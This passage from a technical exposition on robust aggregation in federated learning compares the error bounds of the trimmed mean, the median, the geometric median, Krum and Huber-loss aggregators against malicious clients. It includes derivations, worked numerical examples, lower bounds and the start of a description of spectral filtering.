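**Chance.** Let P(z) be the probability that an honest client's average is at most z. G(z) is the observed share among (1 − α)m honest clients, and changing one client's data changes it by at most 1/((1 − α)m). A standard concentration inequality then limits the difference between G(z) and P(z) to

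r = √( log(4/δ) / (2(1 − α)m) )

at one point above μ and one point below it, except with probability δ.

**Departure from the normal distribution.** P(z) is unknown, but each client averages n values, so P(z) should be close to a normal distribution. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which dates from 1941 and 1942, limits the difference. If Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and γ is the absolute skewness of a single value, then for every u

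|P(μ + u·σ/√n) − Φ(u)| ≤ 0.4748·γ/√n

This limit is the same for every u. With n = 1,000 and normal noise, it is about 0.024. That is too large to be useful far out in the tails, where the probability of exceeding three standard deviations is only about 0.001, but it matters little in the middle of the distribution, where P(z) is near 1/2. The median's analysis therefore needs a finite third moment but no assumption about exponential tails.

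Combining the three, the median is at most μ + u·σ/√n if

Φ(u) = 1/2 + α + r + 0.4748·γ/√n

and the same argument below μ gives the corresponding lower limit. The remaining step turns this equation into an explicit bound on u.

### The constant C_ε

The slope of Φ is the normal density, which is about 0.4 in the centre and falls towards both sides. If the density were 0.4 everywhere, moving up by a probability of 0.1 would require a distance of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Where the density is lower, the same change in probability requires a longer distance. The proof assumes that

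α + r + 0.4748·γ/√n ≤ 1/2 − ε

for some positive ε. Then u cannot lie beyond the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability ε, and the density up to that point is never lower than at the point itself. C_ε is 1 divided by this lowest density:

C_ε = √(2π)·exp( (Φ⁻¹(1 − ε))²/2 )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The final bound is

|median − μ| ≤ C_ε·(σ/√n)·( α + r + 0.4748·γ/√n )

The constant is about 2.5 when ε is close to 1/2, about 4 at ε = 1/6 and about 37 at ε = 0.01. So as the sum of the three terms approaches 1/2, the guarantee becomes very weak before it stops applying.

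Suppose the noise in the example is normal, which means γ ≈ 1.6. The three terms are then 0.1 for the malicious clients, 0.182 for chance and 0.024 for the Berry–Esseen theorem, adding up to 0.306. That leaves ε = 0.194, for which C_ε is about 3.6. The bound is

3.6 · 0.032 · 0.306 ≈ 0.035

or about half of the trimmed mean's 0.069. The largest of the three terms is chance and not the attack, so more clients help here. With 10,000 clients and the same malicious fraction, r falls to 0.018 and the bound to 0.012.

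With n = 1, the Berry–Esseen term alone is 0.76, so the condition cannot hold for any positive ε and the theorem gives no bound. In this example, the theorem requires at least 13 data points per client. The condition also fails if too many clients are malicious. With 100 clients and 1,000 points each, it first fails at 28 malicious clients, well below half.

These failures come from the proof. If the noise is normal, then a single value is already normally distributed, and the median needs no averaging to work well. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, avoid the problem by leaving the distribution of the averages in the bound. Applied to client averages with a malicious fraction α, their theorem limits the median's error to the larger of the distances from μ to the two quantiles at

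1/2 ± ( α + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) )

For normal noise, these quantiles are easy to look up. In the example, the result is about 0.023 with 1,000 points per client and 0.72 with one point. The attacker in this analysis may also look at the data before choosing which values to corrupt. The disadvantage is that using this bound requires knowing something about the distribution's quantiles near its centre, whereas the version with C_ε needs only σ and γ.

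### Where the term of order 1/n comes from

In the median's bound, the Berry–Esseen term 0.4748·γ/√n is a change in probability. Multiplying it by C_ε·σ/√n converts it into a distance and produces the 1/n term, which accounts for the median's bias under skewed noise.

To see the effect, suppose the values at single data points follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long right tail. With n = 1, the median is 0.693, so a server that took the median of infinitely many honest clients would have an error of 0.307. With n = 10, the average of the values has a median of 0.967, and the error is 0.033. With n = 100, the error is 0.0033. These errors are all close to 1/(3n). The bound has the correct dependence on n but a much larger constant. For this distribution, γ is about 2.4, and even with the smallest possible C_ε the last term is 2.9/n, almost nine times the actual bias.

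The trimmed mean is also biased if the noise is skewed, because the values dropped from the long tail lie farther from the mean than the equal number dropped from the other end. This bias disappears as β goes to zero, and the term 3βs in the bound covers it. A server that expects few malicious clients can therefore trim little and keep the bias small. The median always discards everything except the middle, so its bias from skew stays the same however few clients are malicious.

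de Juan and Mazuelas prove that no clever choice of group size removes the problem. In their setting, an attacker corrupts a fraction a of the individual data points, and the statistician divides the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages. With n points per group, up to a fraction an of the groups contain a corrupted point. Replacing α by an in the median's rate, and ignoring the sampling error, gives

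a√n + 1/n

Larger groups increase the first term and reduce the second. The sum is smallest when n is of order a^(−2/3), which gives an error of order a^(2/3). This is provably the best possible order for the median of group averages over all sub-exponential distributions, whatever the number of groups. The trimmed mean has an error of order a·log(1/a), which is smaller for small a. For symmetric distributions such as the normal, the bias vanishes and the median has an error of order a.

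### Comparing the two rules

The following table compares the published guarantees. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | α/√n + 1/√(nm), if β is a fixed multiple of α | α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n |
| Assumption on the noise | v-sub-exponential | Bounded variance and absolute skewness |
| What the server must know to run the rule | An upper limit β on the malicious fraction | Nothing |

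In the example, the trimmed mean's bound is twice as large as the median's, even though its rate is never worse, because the rates leave out parts of the bounds. Splitting both bounds by source of error shows where the difference arises.

| Source of error | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Skewness | included in the first row | 0.003 |
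| Total | 0.069 | 0.035 |

The median has a larger error from chance than the trimmed mean, because it uses less of the information in the honest numbers. But its error term for malicious clients is less than a quarter of the trimmed mean's. The trimmed mean's bound treats as many as 30 numbers as deviating by s, the largest honest deviation, which is 4.6 standard deviations of a client's average. In the median's bound, the malicious clients shift the middle by a tenth of the distribution, which is about 0.36 standard deviations because the honest numbers lie close together there. The rates don't show this difference because they treat s as being of order 1/√n and omit the factor √(log m).

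Comparing the bounds does not show which rule is more accurate, because one bound may be looser than the other. For normal noise, the actual effect of the worst attack is easy to calculate if the attacker picked its clients before seeing the data. In this attack, all malicious clients send a huge number. The trimmed mean with β = α then averages all the honest numbers except the lowest βm, and the median becomes the 1/(2(1 − α)) quantile of the honest numbers. The last two columns show the resulting shifts, without sampling error.

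| m | n | α | Bound, trimmed mean | Bound, median | Actual shift, trimmed mean | Actual shift, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.0067 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.012 | 0.0067 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.35 | none | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 8.3 | none | 0.21 | 0.14 |

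If the noise is normal, the median is better than the trimmed mean against this attack, but at α = 0.1 only by a factor of about 1.5, compared with the factor of 5.5 that the bounds for 10,000 clients suggest. This ordering agrees with de Juan and Mazuelas' summary of known results for normal data, in which the median's error is of order α and the trimmed mean's is of order α·√(log(1/α)). The median's advantage therefore grows slowly as α decreases. At α = 0.001, the trimmed mean's shift is about 2.7 times the median's.

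The last two rows also show that we can infer little about a rule's actual error from a missing bound. The theorem offers no guarantee for the median at n = 1 or at α = 0.3, but the median shifts less than the trimmed mean in both cases.

When the noise is skewed, the trimmed mean can be more accurate than the median. The 1/n term in the median's rate matters only if it is larger than both of the other terms, which requires n to be smaller than m and α to be smaller than 1/√n. A system with many phones, little data on each and few attackers would meet both conditions. For example, with 10,000 clients that each hold ten data points from the exponential distribution above, and 1% of clients malicious, the first two terms are each about 0.003 and 1/n is 0.1. If all malicious clients send hugely negative numbers, the median is about 0.037 below μ, of which 0.033 is bias from the skew. The trimmed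 mean with β = 0.01 is about 0.011 below μ.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the same division for models with few parameters, where the trimmed mean has the best possible rate and the median also has it if n is at least of the order of m. In the paper's summary of the errors for whole gradient vectors, the malicious term grows in proportion to d for the trimmed mean and to √d for the median. So for large models, the trimmed mean is not always better, even when only the rates are compared.

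### Does the trimmed mean need light tails?

The proof of the trimmed mean's error bound needs sub-exponential tails because it uses s, the largest honest deviation, to bound values that the trimmed mean mostly discards. The comparison table suggests preferring the median when that assumption is in doubt, which was reasonable in 2018 but depends on this particular proof.

Two works show that this dependence is avoidable. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves that a simple variant of the trimmed mean has the best possible error, up to a constant, for every one-dimensional distribution with finite variance, even if an attacker corrupts part of the sample. Oliveira and colleagues prove a similar result for the ordinary trimmed mean. They treat the values at the two cut-off points as fixed. The uncorrupted values between the cut-offs are then independent draws from a distribution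 with a bounded range, so Bernstein's inequality applies to them regardless of the original distribution's tails.

Applied to the m client averages with only the variance bounded, the theorem of Oliveira and colleagues gives an error of at most

C·(σ/√n)·( √α + √(log(4/δ)/m) )

where C depends on how much of the sample the rule trims. The malicious term now contains √α instead of α, which is about three times as much at α = 0.1. If the client averages also have a finite p-th moment for some p above 2, the exponent of α improves from 1/2 to 1 − 1/p. For light-tailed averages, which have all moments, it comes arbitrarily close to 1. The same rule with the same trimming achieves all of these rates, so the server does not have to know how heavy the tails are.

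However, the theorem does not give a value for C, so it cannot improve on the 0.069 in the example. It also requires trimming more values at each end than there are malicious clients, namely αm + log(4/δ), with the logarithm rounded up. For 100 clients with ten malicious ones and δ = 1%, this means 16 values at each end instead of ten. Oliveira and colleagues consider it a weakness that the server has to know the malicious fraction, and leave open whether this is necessary.

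The median does not have this problem, because a server can run it without knowing α. However, the server still needs an upper limit on α to calculate the median's error bound.

### Experiments with both rules

Yin and colleagues also compared the two rules in training. In the wrong-label test with 40 machines from the first section, the trimmed mean reached a test accuracy of 86.9% and the median 87.2%. They also trained a convolutional network on the same handwritten digits with ten machines, one of which had wrong labels. Each machine used a tenth of its data in each step. Plain averaging reached 77.3%, the median 87.4% and the trimmed mean 90.7%, compared with 94.3% without an attack.

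The second result fits the analysis of sampling error. With ten machines and β = 0.1, the trimmed mean averages eight numbers per coordinate, while the median averages only the middle two. For large samples of normal noise, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the plain average, and sampling error matters a great deal with so few machines. But this is a single comparison on one data set, so the result could have other causes, and the bounds allow for much worse attacks than machines with wrong labels.

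More recent experiments found little difference between the two rules. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) compares them inside another training method, for a classification model in which most parameters are zero. It covers nine combinations of local sample size, noise distribution and fraction of malicious clients, with attacks that include reversing the sign of every coordinate. Under both rules, the estimation error fell quickly in the first rounds and then levelled off, usually at a lower level when clients had more data. The paper describes the remaining difference as "secondary".

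When each client has at least as many data points as there are clients, the choice between the two rules therefore depends less on their rates than on whether the server has a reliable upper limit on the fraction of malicious clients. If clients have only a few data points each and the noise is skewed, the trimmed mean's smaller bias is a strong reason to prefer it.

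## Deriving the error of the geometric median and Krum

Rules that treat each coordinate separately can miss a gradient that is suspicious only as a whole. Suppose gradients have 100 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A vector that is three standard deviations too high in every coordinate could pass as honest in any one of them, but it lies 30 away from the population gradient, while honest vectors lie about 10 away. The geometric median, Krum and the Huber-loss aggregator instead compare distances between whole vectors.

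The examples below keep the previous section's setting, with m = 100, q = 10 and n = 1,000, but the model now has d = 100 parameters, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. An honest client's gradient is then typically √(d/n) ≈ 0.32 from the population gradient, and the average of all 90 honest gradients is typically about 0.033 from it.

### The geometric median of batch averages

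The geometric median of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total distance to them. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. Minimising the total squared distance instead would give the plain average. Chen and colleagues combine the two:

1. Before training, the server divides the m clients into k batches of m/k clients each.
2. In every round, it averages the gradients within each batch.
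3. It takes the geometric median of the k averages as its aggregated gradient.

With k = 1 this is the plain average, and with k = m it is the geometric median of the clients' own gradients.

One malicious client can move the average of its batch anywhere. But each client belongs to only one batch, so q malicious clients spoil at most q batches, even if the attacker controls different clients in each round. At least k − q batches contain only honest gradients. They are guaranteed to form a majority only if k is greater than 2q, which means at least 21 batches in the example. The smallest such number that divides 100 evenly is 25. Each batch then has four clients, and an attacker with one client in each of ten batches spoils 40% of the batches.

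### Why a clear majority is enough

Suppose that a share of at least 1 − τ of the k vectors lies within a distance r of the population gradient, where τ is below 1/2. The others can be anywhere. Chen and colleagues' lemma states that the geometric median then lies within

2(1 − τ)/(1 − 2τ) · r

of the population gradient. The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Measure all vectors from the population gradient, so that it becomes the origin, and call them z₁, …, zₖ and their geometric median z*. For a vector within r of the origin,

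‖z* − zᵢ‖ ≥ ‖z*‖ − ‖zᵢ‖ ≥ ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖z*‖ − 2r

and for any other vector

‖z* − zᵢ‖ ≥ ‖zᵢ‖ − ‖z*‖

If G vectors lie within r, adding up all k inequalities gives

total distance from z* ≥ total distance from the origin + (2G − k)‖z*‖ − 2Gr

Since z* minimizes the total distance, the last two terms sum to at most zero. Hence ‖z*‖ ≤ 2Gr/(2G − k), and substituting G ≥ (1 − τ)k gives the lemma.

The constant is 2.25 at τ = 0.1, 6 at τ = 0.4 and 26 at τ = 0.48. Considering directions as well as distances gives a smaller one. At the geometric median, the unit vectors pointing towards the k vectors cancel out. Suppose the median is at a distance D > r from the origin. Every vector within r of the origin then pulls the median towards the origin with a strength of at least √(1 − r²/D²), and the rest pull it away with a strength of at most 1 each. The two sides can balance only if (1 − τ)·√(1 − r²/D²) ≤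 τ, which means

D ≤ (1 − τ)/√(1 − 2τ) · r

At τ = 0.4 this constant is 1.34 instead of 6.

In practice a server can only approximate the geometric median. If the approximation's total distance to the vectors is 1 + γ times the minimum, the lemma's bound grows by up to γ/(1 − 2τ) times the length of the longest vector, which an attacker can make very large. Chen and colleagues therefore discard batch averages above a certain length before computing the median, and set γ to 1/N, where N = mn is the total number of data points.

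### From the lemma to the error rate

An honest batch average covers N/k data points. If the noise is sub-exponential in every direction, the average deviates from the population gradient by an amount of order √(dk/N), and the lemma multiplies this by a constant. With k a fixed multiple of q, such as 2.5q, the gradient error is of order

√(dq/N) = √(d·αm/(mn)) = √(αd/n)

If there are no malicious clients, k = 1 gives √(d/N), the usual sampling error.

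A few honest batch averages may be far from the population gradient by chance. In the example, the attacker spoils ten of the 25 batches, so two more can be too far off and still leave a majority of 13. If each honest batch average has a 1% chance of being too far off, the chance that more than two of the 25 are too far off is about 0.2%. This count includes the batches that the attacker will spoil, so it also covers an attacker who looks at the data and deliberately spoils the good ones. However, allowing for two more bad batches raises τ to 0.48, where both constants are larger.

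Chen and colleagues require N/k to be at least a constant times d·log(N/k) so that the bound holds for every model at once. This condition applies to the data in a batch, so a single client may hold fewer data points than the model has parameters, as is common when the clients are phones.

The new rate is of order √α·√(d/n), which is larger than the coordinate-wise median's malicious term of order α·√(d/n). In the example, where α = 0.1, the new rate gives 0.1 and the median's gives 0.032. At α = 0.01 they differ by a factor of ten. Each client would need 1/α times as much data to make up the difference. For large models the new rate still compares well with the published rate for the trimmed mean, αd/√n, which is larger once d exceeds 1/α. However, the two rates rest on different assumptions, because the new rate requires a condition on the noise in every direction and the trimmed mean's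 requires one on each coordinate.

The loss arises because the batches are small. Since k must exceed 2q, each batch has fewer than 1/(2α) clients, which is fewer than five in the example. The radius r in the lemma is the error of a single batch average, and the lemma does not account for errors that cancel between batches. A larger k tolerates more malicious clients but leaves fewer clients to average in each batch, so r grows.

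### Does a larger number of batches really hurt?

Chen and colleagues warn that this trade-off may be "an artifact of our proof", and a calculation for Gaussian noise supports them. Suppose the malicious clients all send a huge vector in the same direction, chosen before they see the data, and spoil q batches. In many dimensions, the honest averages are nearly perpendicular to this direction, and each is about R = √(dk/N) away from the population gradient. Once the median has moved a distance s, each honest batch pulls it back with strength s/√(R² + s²). Setting (k − q) times this equal to q gives

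s = x/√(1 − 2x) · √(dk/N), where x = q/k

The table compares the resulting error, including sampling error, with the two versions of the bound.

| Batches | Clients per batch | Bound, Chen and colleagues' constant | Bound, smaller constant | Error under this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.048 |

With the smaller constant, the bound rises with the number of batches while the actual error falls. If k is 2.5q, the attack causes an error of order √(dq/N), so the published rate is correct for that choice. If every client is its own batch, the shift is α/√(1 − 2α)·√(d/n), which is proportional to α when α is small. In the example, this shift is 0.035, while the coordinate-wise median shifts by 0.044 if the attacker sends huge values in every coordinate.

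Grouping can still help when the noise is skewed, because averaging more points before taking the median reduces its bias.

A sharper analysis exists for the case without malicious clients. In *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, Minsker and Strawn (2023) prove that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−√k), the error is at most

C·( √(tr Σ/N) + √(‖Σ‖·k/N) )

Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient at one data point, tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The older bound is of order √(tr Σ·k/N), and in the new bound k no longer multiplies the dimension. Without constants, the new bound is 0.047 in the example with 25 batches, compared with 0.16 for the older one. The theorem allows heavy tails, but it requires slightly more than finite variance, and the distribution must not be too concentrated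 near any point. The bound cannot hold unchanged when a fixed share of batches is spoiled, because the attack above still causes an error of order √(dk/N).

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule returns one of the received gradients unchanged. For each gradient, the server sums the squared distances to its m − q − 2 closest neighbours, and it returns the gradient with the lowest sum.

Krum's score must leave out the most distant vectors. If it included every vector, two malicious clients could control the result. One sends a remote vector, which drags the overall average away from the honest gradients. The other sends exactly that average, which is selected because it minimizes the sum of squared distances to all the vectors.

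Krum's guarantee requires 2q + 2 < m, so it allows up to 48 malicious clients out of 100. An honest vector has q + 1 vectors outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of them must be honest. Every malicious neighbour is therefore at least as close as some honest vector, so the honest scores can be bounded using only distances between honest vectors. If Krum selects a malicious vector, its score is no higher than any honest vector's. At least m − 2q − 2 of its neighbours are honest, which is a positive number under the condition on q, so its low score means it must lie fairly close to them.

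If honest clients average n fresh data points in each round, and each coordinate has standard deviation σ at one data point, the result is

‖E[Krum's output] − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ c·σ·√(d/n)

c = √( 2·( m − q + (q(m − q − 2) + q²(m − q − 1))/(m − 2q − 2) ) )

For m = 100 and q = 10, the fraction is (880 + 8,900)/78 ≈ 125.4, so c = √(2 · (90 + 125.4)) ≈ 20.8. The bound is therefore 20.8 · 0.32 ≈ 6.6, about 20 times the typical error of a single honest client. It applies only to the expected output. With 1,000 clients and the same malicious fraction, c rises to 157.

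Much of this constant comes from the proof, which adds up the possible errors of all the honest clients even though Krum selects only one client. Even with no malicious clients, c would be 14.1 for 100 clients. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a smaller constant is possible.

They call a rule Byzantine-resilient if its expected output points roughly in the direction of the population gradient. More precisely, there must be an angle θ below 90 degrees such that the inner product of the two is at least (1 − sin θ)·‖∇F(w)‖², which must be positive. The second to fourth moments of the output's length must also be limited by those of an honest gradient. Krum meets this definition with

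sin θ = c·σ·√(d/n) / ‖∇F(w)‖

so the population gradient must be longer than c·σ·√(d/n). As training approaches an optimum, the population gradient shrinks to zero but the noise generally does not, and the guarantee lapses. In the example this happens once the gradient is shorter than 6.6. To keep the guarantee down to a length of 0.1, each client would need about 4.3 million fresh data points per round.

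Krum also loses accuracy under crude attacks. If the malicious clients send extreme values, Krum returns one honest client's gradient and discards the other 89. In 100 dimensions, even the most central honest gradient is about 0.26 away from the population gradient, roughly eight times as far as the average of all 90, and adding more clients barely changes Krum's distance.

In a subtler attack, the ten malicious clients lower their scores by all sending the same vector, 0.25 away from the population gradient. Each then has nine neighbours at distance zero and a score of about 12, compared with about 14 for the best honest vector, so Krum selects the malicious vector. The error is no larger than an honest client's, but the attacker chooses its direction and can repeat it in every round, so it does not average out.

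Blanchard and colleagues also describe m-Krum, in which the server repeatedly uses Krum to select a vector and remove it from the list, then averages the selected vectors. Averaging should reduce sampling error, but their theorem gives m-Krum the same constant as Krum because the proof bounds each selected vector separately.

### The Huber-loss aggregator

The Huber loss is a standard tool of robust statistics that treats small deviations like squared distances and large ones like plain distances. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, extend it from numbers to vectors. If all clients have the same amount of data, the server chooses the point g that minimises the sum of φ(‖g − xᵢ‖) over the received vectors xᵢ, where

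φ(u) = u²/2 if u ≤ T, and T·u − T²/2 if u > T

Each vector pulls the result towards itself with a strength equal to its distance from the result, up to a maximum of T. The rule becomes the plain average when T is very large and the geometric median as T approaches zero. To compute the result, the server repeatedly takes a weighted average, giving weight 1 to vectors within T of the current point and weight T/u to a vector at a larger distance u.

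Zhao and colleagues assume identically distributed data and noise that is sub-exponential in every direction. If T is of order √((d/n)·log(mn/δ)), the gradient error is, up to a constant, at most

( α/√(1 − 2α) · 1/√n + 1/√(mn) ) · √(d·log(mn/δ))

for every model at once. The malicious term is proportional to α when α is small, and contains the same factor α/√(1 − 2α) as the shift of the ungrouped geometric median under Gaussian noise. This guarantee also covers skewed noise. For a fixed d, it matches the smallest possible error up to a logarithm, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its dependence on d is not the best possible. The server does not have to know α to set T, although it needs an estimate of the noise.

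In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. Let r₀ be an upper limit on the distance between any honest gradient and the population gradient, and let Δ₀ be the same limit for the average of all m gradients before the attack. If T ≥ 3r₀ and α ≤ 1/4, the error is at most

2αT + Δ₀

All three numbers follow from the pulls on the result balancing out. Suppose every honest gradient lies within T of the result and therefore pulls with its full distance, as in a plain average. A malicious vector pulls with at most T, so the result is at most αT/(1 − α) from the honest average. For α ≤ 1/4, this is at most T/3. The honest average is at most 2r₀ ≤ 2T/3 from any honest gradient, so every honest gradient does lie within T of the result. Compared with a round without an attack, each malicious client adds a pull of at most T and removes an honest pull of at most T, so the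 result is at most 2αT from the average of all m original gradients.

In the example, r₀ is about 0.46, so T is 1.37 and the bound is 0.27 + 0.04 ≈ 0.32. With this threshold, malicious clients that send huge vectors can shift the result by 0.15, over four times as far as they can shift the ungrouped geometric median. A smaller T would be safer against this attack, but the theorem would no longer apply.

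Zhao and colleagues seem to use such a smaller threshold in their experiments. In one, they train a linear regression with 50 parameters on 500 clients, a fifth of them malicious, with 20 data points each, and set T = 1. If the features are standard normal, honest gradients at the true model are typically √(50/20) ≈ 1.6 away from the population gradient, so 3r₀ would be well above 4. The rule performed well against all four attacks tested, including one designed against it, while Krum failed against an attack designed against Krum. These results support the rule with a smaller threshold than the explicit bound allows, which brings it closer to the geometric median.

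The analysis also covers clients with different amounts of data. A client with nᵢ data points has weight nᵢ in the sum and a threshold of T₀ + M/√nᵢ, where T₀ and M depend on the noise, the dimension and the amount of data. A client with little data may therefore lie further from the others before the rule limits its influence. For this case, Zhao and colleagues redefine α as the malicious clients' share of all clients or their share of all data, whichever is larger. When α is small, the error has the same order as with equal amounts of data.

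## Comparing a bound with the smallest possible error

An upper bound comes from a proof about one aggregation rule, so it cannot show whether another rule would do much better. For that we need a lower bound, which is an error that no rule can avoid. A rule's upper bound can be improved only by a constant factor if it has the same order as the lower bound.

### Two distributions that look the same

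Yin and colleagues derive their lower bound from a very simple learning problem: estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. Each client is malicious with probability α, independently of the others. They prove that every algorithm has an error of at least the order of

σ·( α/√n + √(d/(nm)) )

with a probability that does not shrink as the amount of data grows. The second term is the usual sampling error for nm data points. The first comes from an argument that they adapt from robust statistics.

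Suppose there is one coordinate and its mean is either μ₁ or μ₂. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be the densities of an honest client's average in the two cases. If the mean is μ₁, each malicious client draws its value from the density

Q₁ = ((1 − α)/α)·max(φ₂ − φ₁, 0)

which produces only values that are more likely under μ₂. Honest and malicious values together then have the density

(1 − α)φ₁ + αQ₁ = (1 − α)·max(φ₁, φ₂)

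If the mean is μ₂, the malicious clients swap the roles of φ₁ and φ₂, and the server receives values with the same density as when the mean is μ₁. The two cases therefore cannot be distinguished, even with unlimited clients, and any estimate is off by at least half the distance between μ₁ and μ₂ in at least one of them.

The total area under Q₁ must be 1, so the area by which φ₂ exceeds φ₁ must equal α/(1 − α). For Gaussian averages with standard deviation σ/√n, this puts the two means at least 2ασ/√n apart.

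With α = 0.1, the area is 1/9 and the exact distance is 0.28·σ/√n, so the unavoidable error is 0.14·σ/√n. For σ = 1 and n = 1,000, this is 0.0044, the same as the median's actual shift under the huge-value attack two sections ago. So for Gaussian noise in one dimension, no rule has a smaller worst-case shift than the median. The trimmed mean's shift of 0.0067 is about 1.5 times the minimum. The malicious terms in the published bounds were 0.012 for the median, roughly three times the minimum, and 0.054 for the trimmed mean, roughly twelve times the minimum.

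The malicious clients in this argument are fairly weak. They must know the true distribution, but they do not see anyone else's data or coordinate their values, so hiding the honest gradients from them would not reduce the term. More communication would not reduce it either, because the proof compares the distributions of a client's entire data set and so also covers a server that collects the raw data.

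### How many malicious clients it takes to matter

The malicious term α/√n exceeds the sampling error √(d/(nm)) once

q > √(dm)

apart from constants. With a single parameter, this means more than about √m malicious clients. That is 10 out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000 and 1,000 out of a million. In a large system, a very small malicious fraction can therefore limit the accuracy. At a fixed malicious fraction, recruiting more clients noticeably reduces the total error only up to this threshold.

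A larger model raises the threshold because sampling error grows with d while the unavoidable malicious term does not. With 100 parameters and 10,000 clients, the two terms are equal at 1,000 malicious clients. If d is larger than m/4, the threshold is above m/2. For Gaussian noise, the unavoidable malicious term is then smaller than the sampling error at every malicious fraction that allows robust aggregation.

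### The effect of the noise assumption

The lower bound for Gaussian noise contains α without a logarithm because the server is given the exact shape of the distribution. If the server is given only a limit on how heavy the tails can be, the attacker can cause a larger error.

Suppose each client holds one data point and the attacker takes over the clients with the largest fraction α of the values. It replaces these values with the centre of the distribution. The server then sees a sample from a distribution without an upper tail, which could just as well be the honest one. The attacker has changed the mean by α times the average distance of the missing values from the centre. That distance depends on the tails:

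- For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the largest fraction α begins at log(1/α), and these values average log(1/α) + 1.
- For a standard Gaussian, they average about √(2·log(1/α)) when α is small.
- If only the variance is bounded, a fraction α of the values can lie as far out as σ/√α, which changes the mean by σ√α.

The following table shows the resulting orders, in units of σ and without constants.

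| What the server knows about the noise | Unavoidable malicious term | α = 0.1 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | √α | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Sub-exponential | α·log(1/α) | 0.23 | 0.0069 |
| Sub-Gaussian | α·√(log(1/α)) | 0.15 | 0.0026 |
| Exactly Gaussian | α | 0.10 | 0.0010 |

The classes hardly differ at a malicious fraction of 10%, but at 0.1% the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 30. In one dimension, the trimmed mean attains the rates in the second and third rows, according to the results by de Juan and Mazuelas quoted in the section on the trimmed mean.

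Averaging over n local points divides every row by √n and removes most of the difference between sub-exponential and sub-Gaussian noise. By Bernstein's inequality, a client's average has Gaussian tails out to the point that matters here once n is at least 2·log(2/α), which is six data points for α = 0.1 and 16 for α = 0.001. The logarithm then appears only under a square root. With more points, the averages become nearly normal, and the median's error can fall to α/√n plus a bias of order 1/n.

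The first row does not improve in this way. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, prove a lower bound of order

σ·√( α/n + d/(nm) )

when only the variance in every direction is limited. Their proof uses a distribution that depends on n. Apart from a constant, a data point has the value σ/√p with a small probability p and is zero otherwise, where p is about α/n. A client then has a chance of α of holding at least one such point. If the attacker controls exactly those clients and has them report zero, the server receives nothing but zeros, although the true mean is σ√p ≈ σ√(α/n).

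With α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, about one data point in 9,500 has a gradient of 97σ. Rare words produce gradients like this. For any fixed distribution with a finite third moment, averaging over more points eventually makes the noise nearly Gaussian. But we cannot use this to prove a guarantee that must hold for every distribution with the same variance.

### The cost of treating coordinates separately

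The dimension appears only in the sampling term of the lower bounds, but in the bounds for the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean it also multiplies the malicious term. The attacker can use the same malicious vectors to shift every coordinate by about ασ/√n, which moves the whole gradient by √d times the unavoidable amount. The coordinate-wise median does incur this extra error in the example with 100 parameters, where it shifts by 0.044 when the malicious vectors contain huge values, compared with 0.0044 in the lower bound.

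Zhu and colleagues criticize the published bounds for hiding this growth in the constant V. If each coordinate has variance 1, then V = √d and the median's bound becomes

α·√(d/n) + √(d²/(nm))

Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, interpret the bounds even less favourably, multiplying the rate by d and by the radius of the parameter space, which is typically of order √d. In linear regression the noise does grow with the distance from the true model, so this growth can add another factor of √d far from the optimum.

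Zhu and colleagues' second objection is that the tail assumptions, bounded skewness and sub-exponential coordinates, are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice. They point out that without these assumptions, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all have a worst-case error of at least order √(αd/n).

The rare-value distribution shows how this happens to the trimmed mean even without an attack. Suppose every coordinate independently follows that distribution, with p chosen so that slightly fewer than a fraction β of the clients have a non-zero average in each coordinate. The trimmed mean then discards nearly all the non-zero values, even though they are honest and necessary for the correct mean. The resulting error is about σ√(β/n) in each coordinate and σ√(βd/n) for the whole vector.

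### Spectral filtering

Malicious vectors can move the average only if they pull in a common direction, and this increases the variance in that direction. Suppose a fraction α of the vectors lies a distance D from the honest average in some direction. They move the overall average by s = αD, and the variance in that direction is at least

α(1 − α)D² = (1 − α)·s²/α

If no direction has a variance above ξ, then s is at most √(αξ/(1 − α)). A server can therefore limit the damage by keeping the variance low in every direction. The bound has a factor of √α and does not depend directly on d.

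Spectral filtering uses this fact. The version by Zhu and colleagues works as follows.

1. Give all m gradients the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted average and find the direction in which the weighted gradients vary most.
3. If the variance in this direction is at most a threshold ξ, stop and return the weighted average.
4. Otherwise, project each gradient's difference from the average onto this direction. Its score is the square of the result.
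5. Multiply each weight by 1 − (score/highest score), rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

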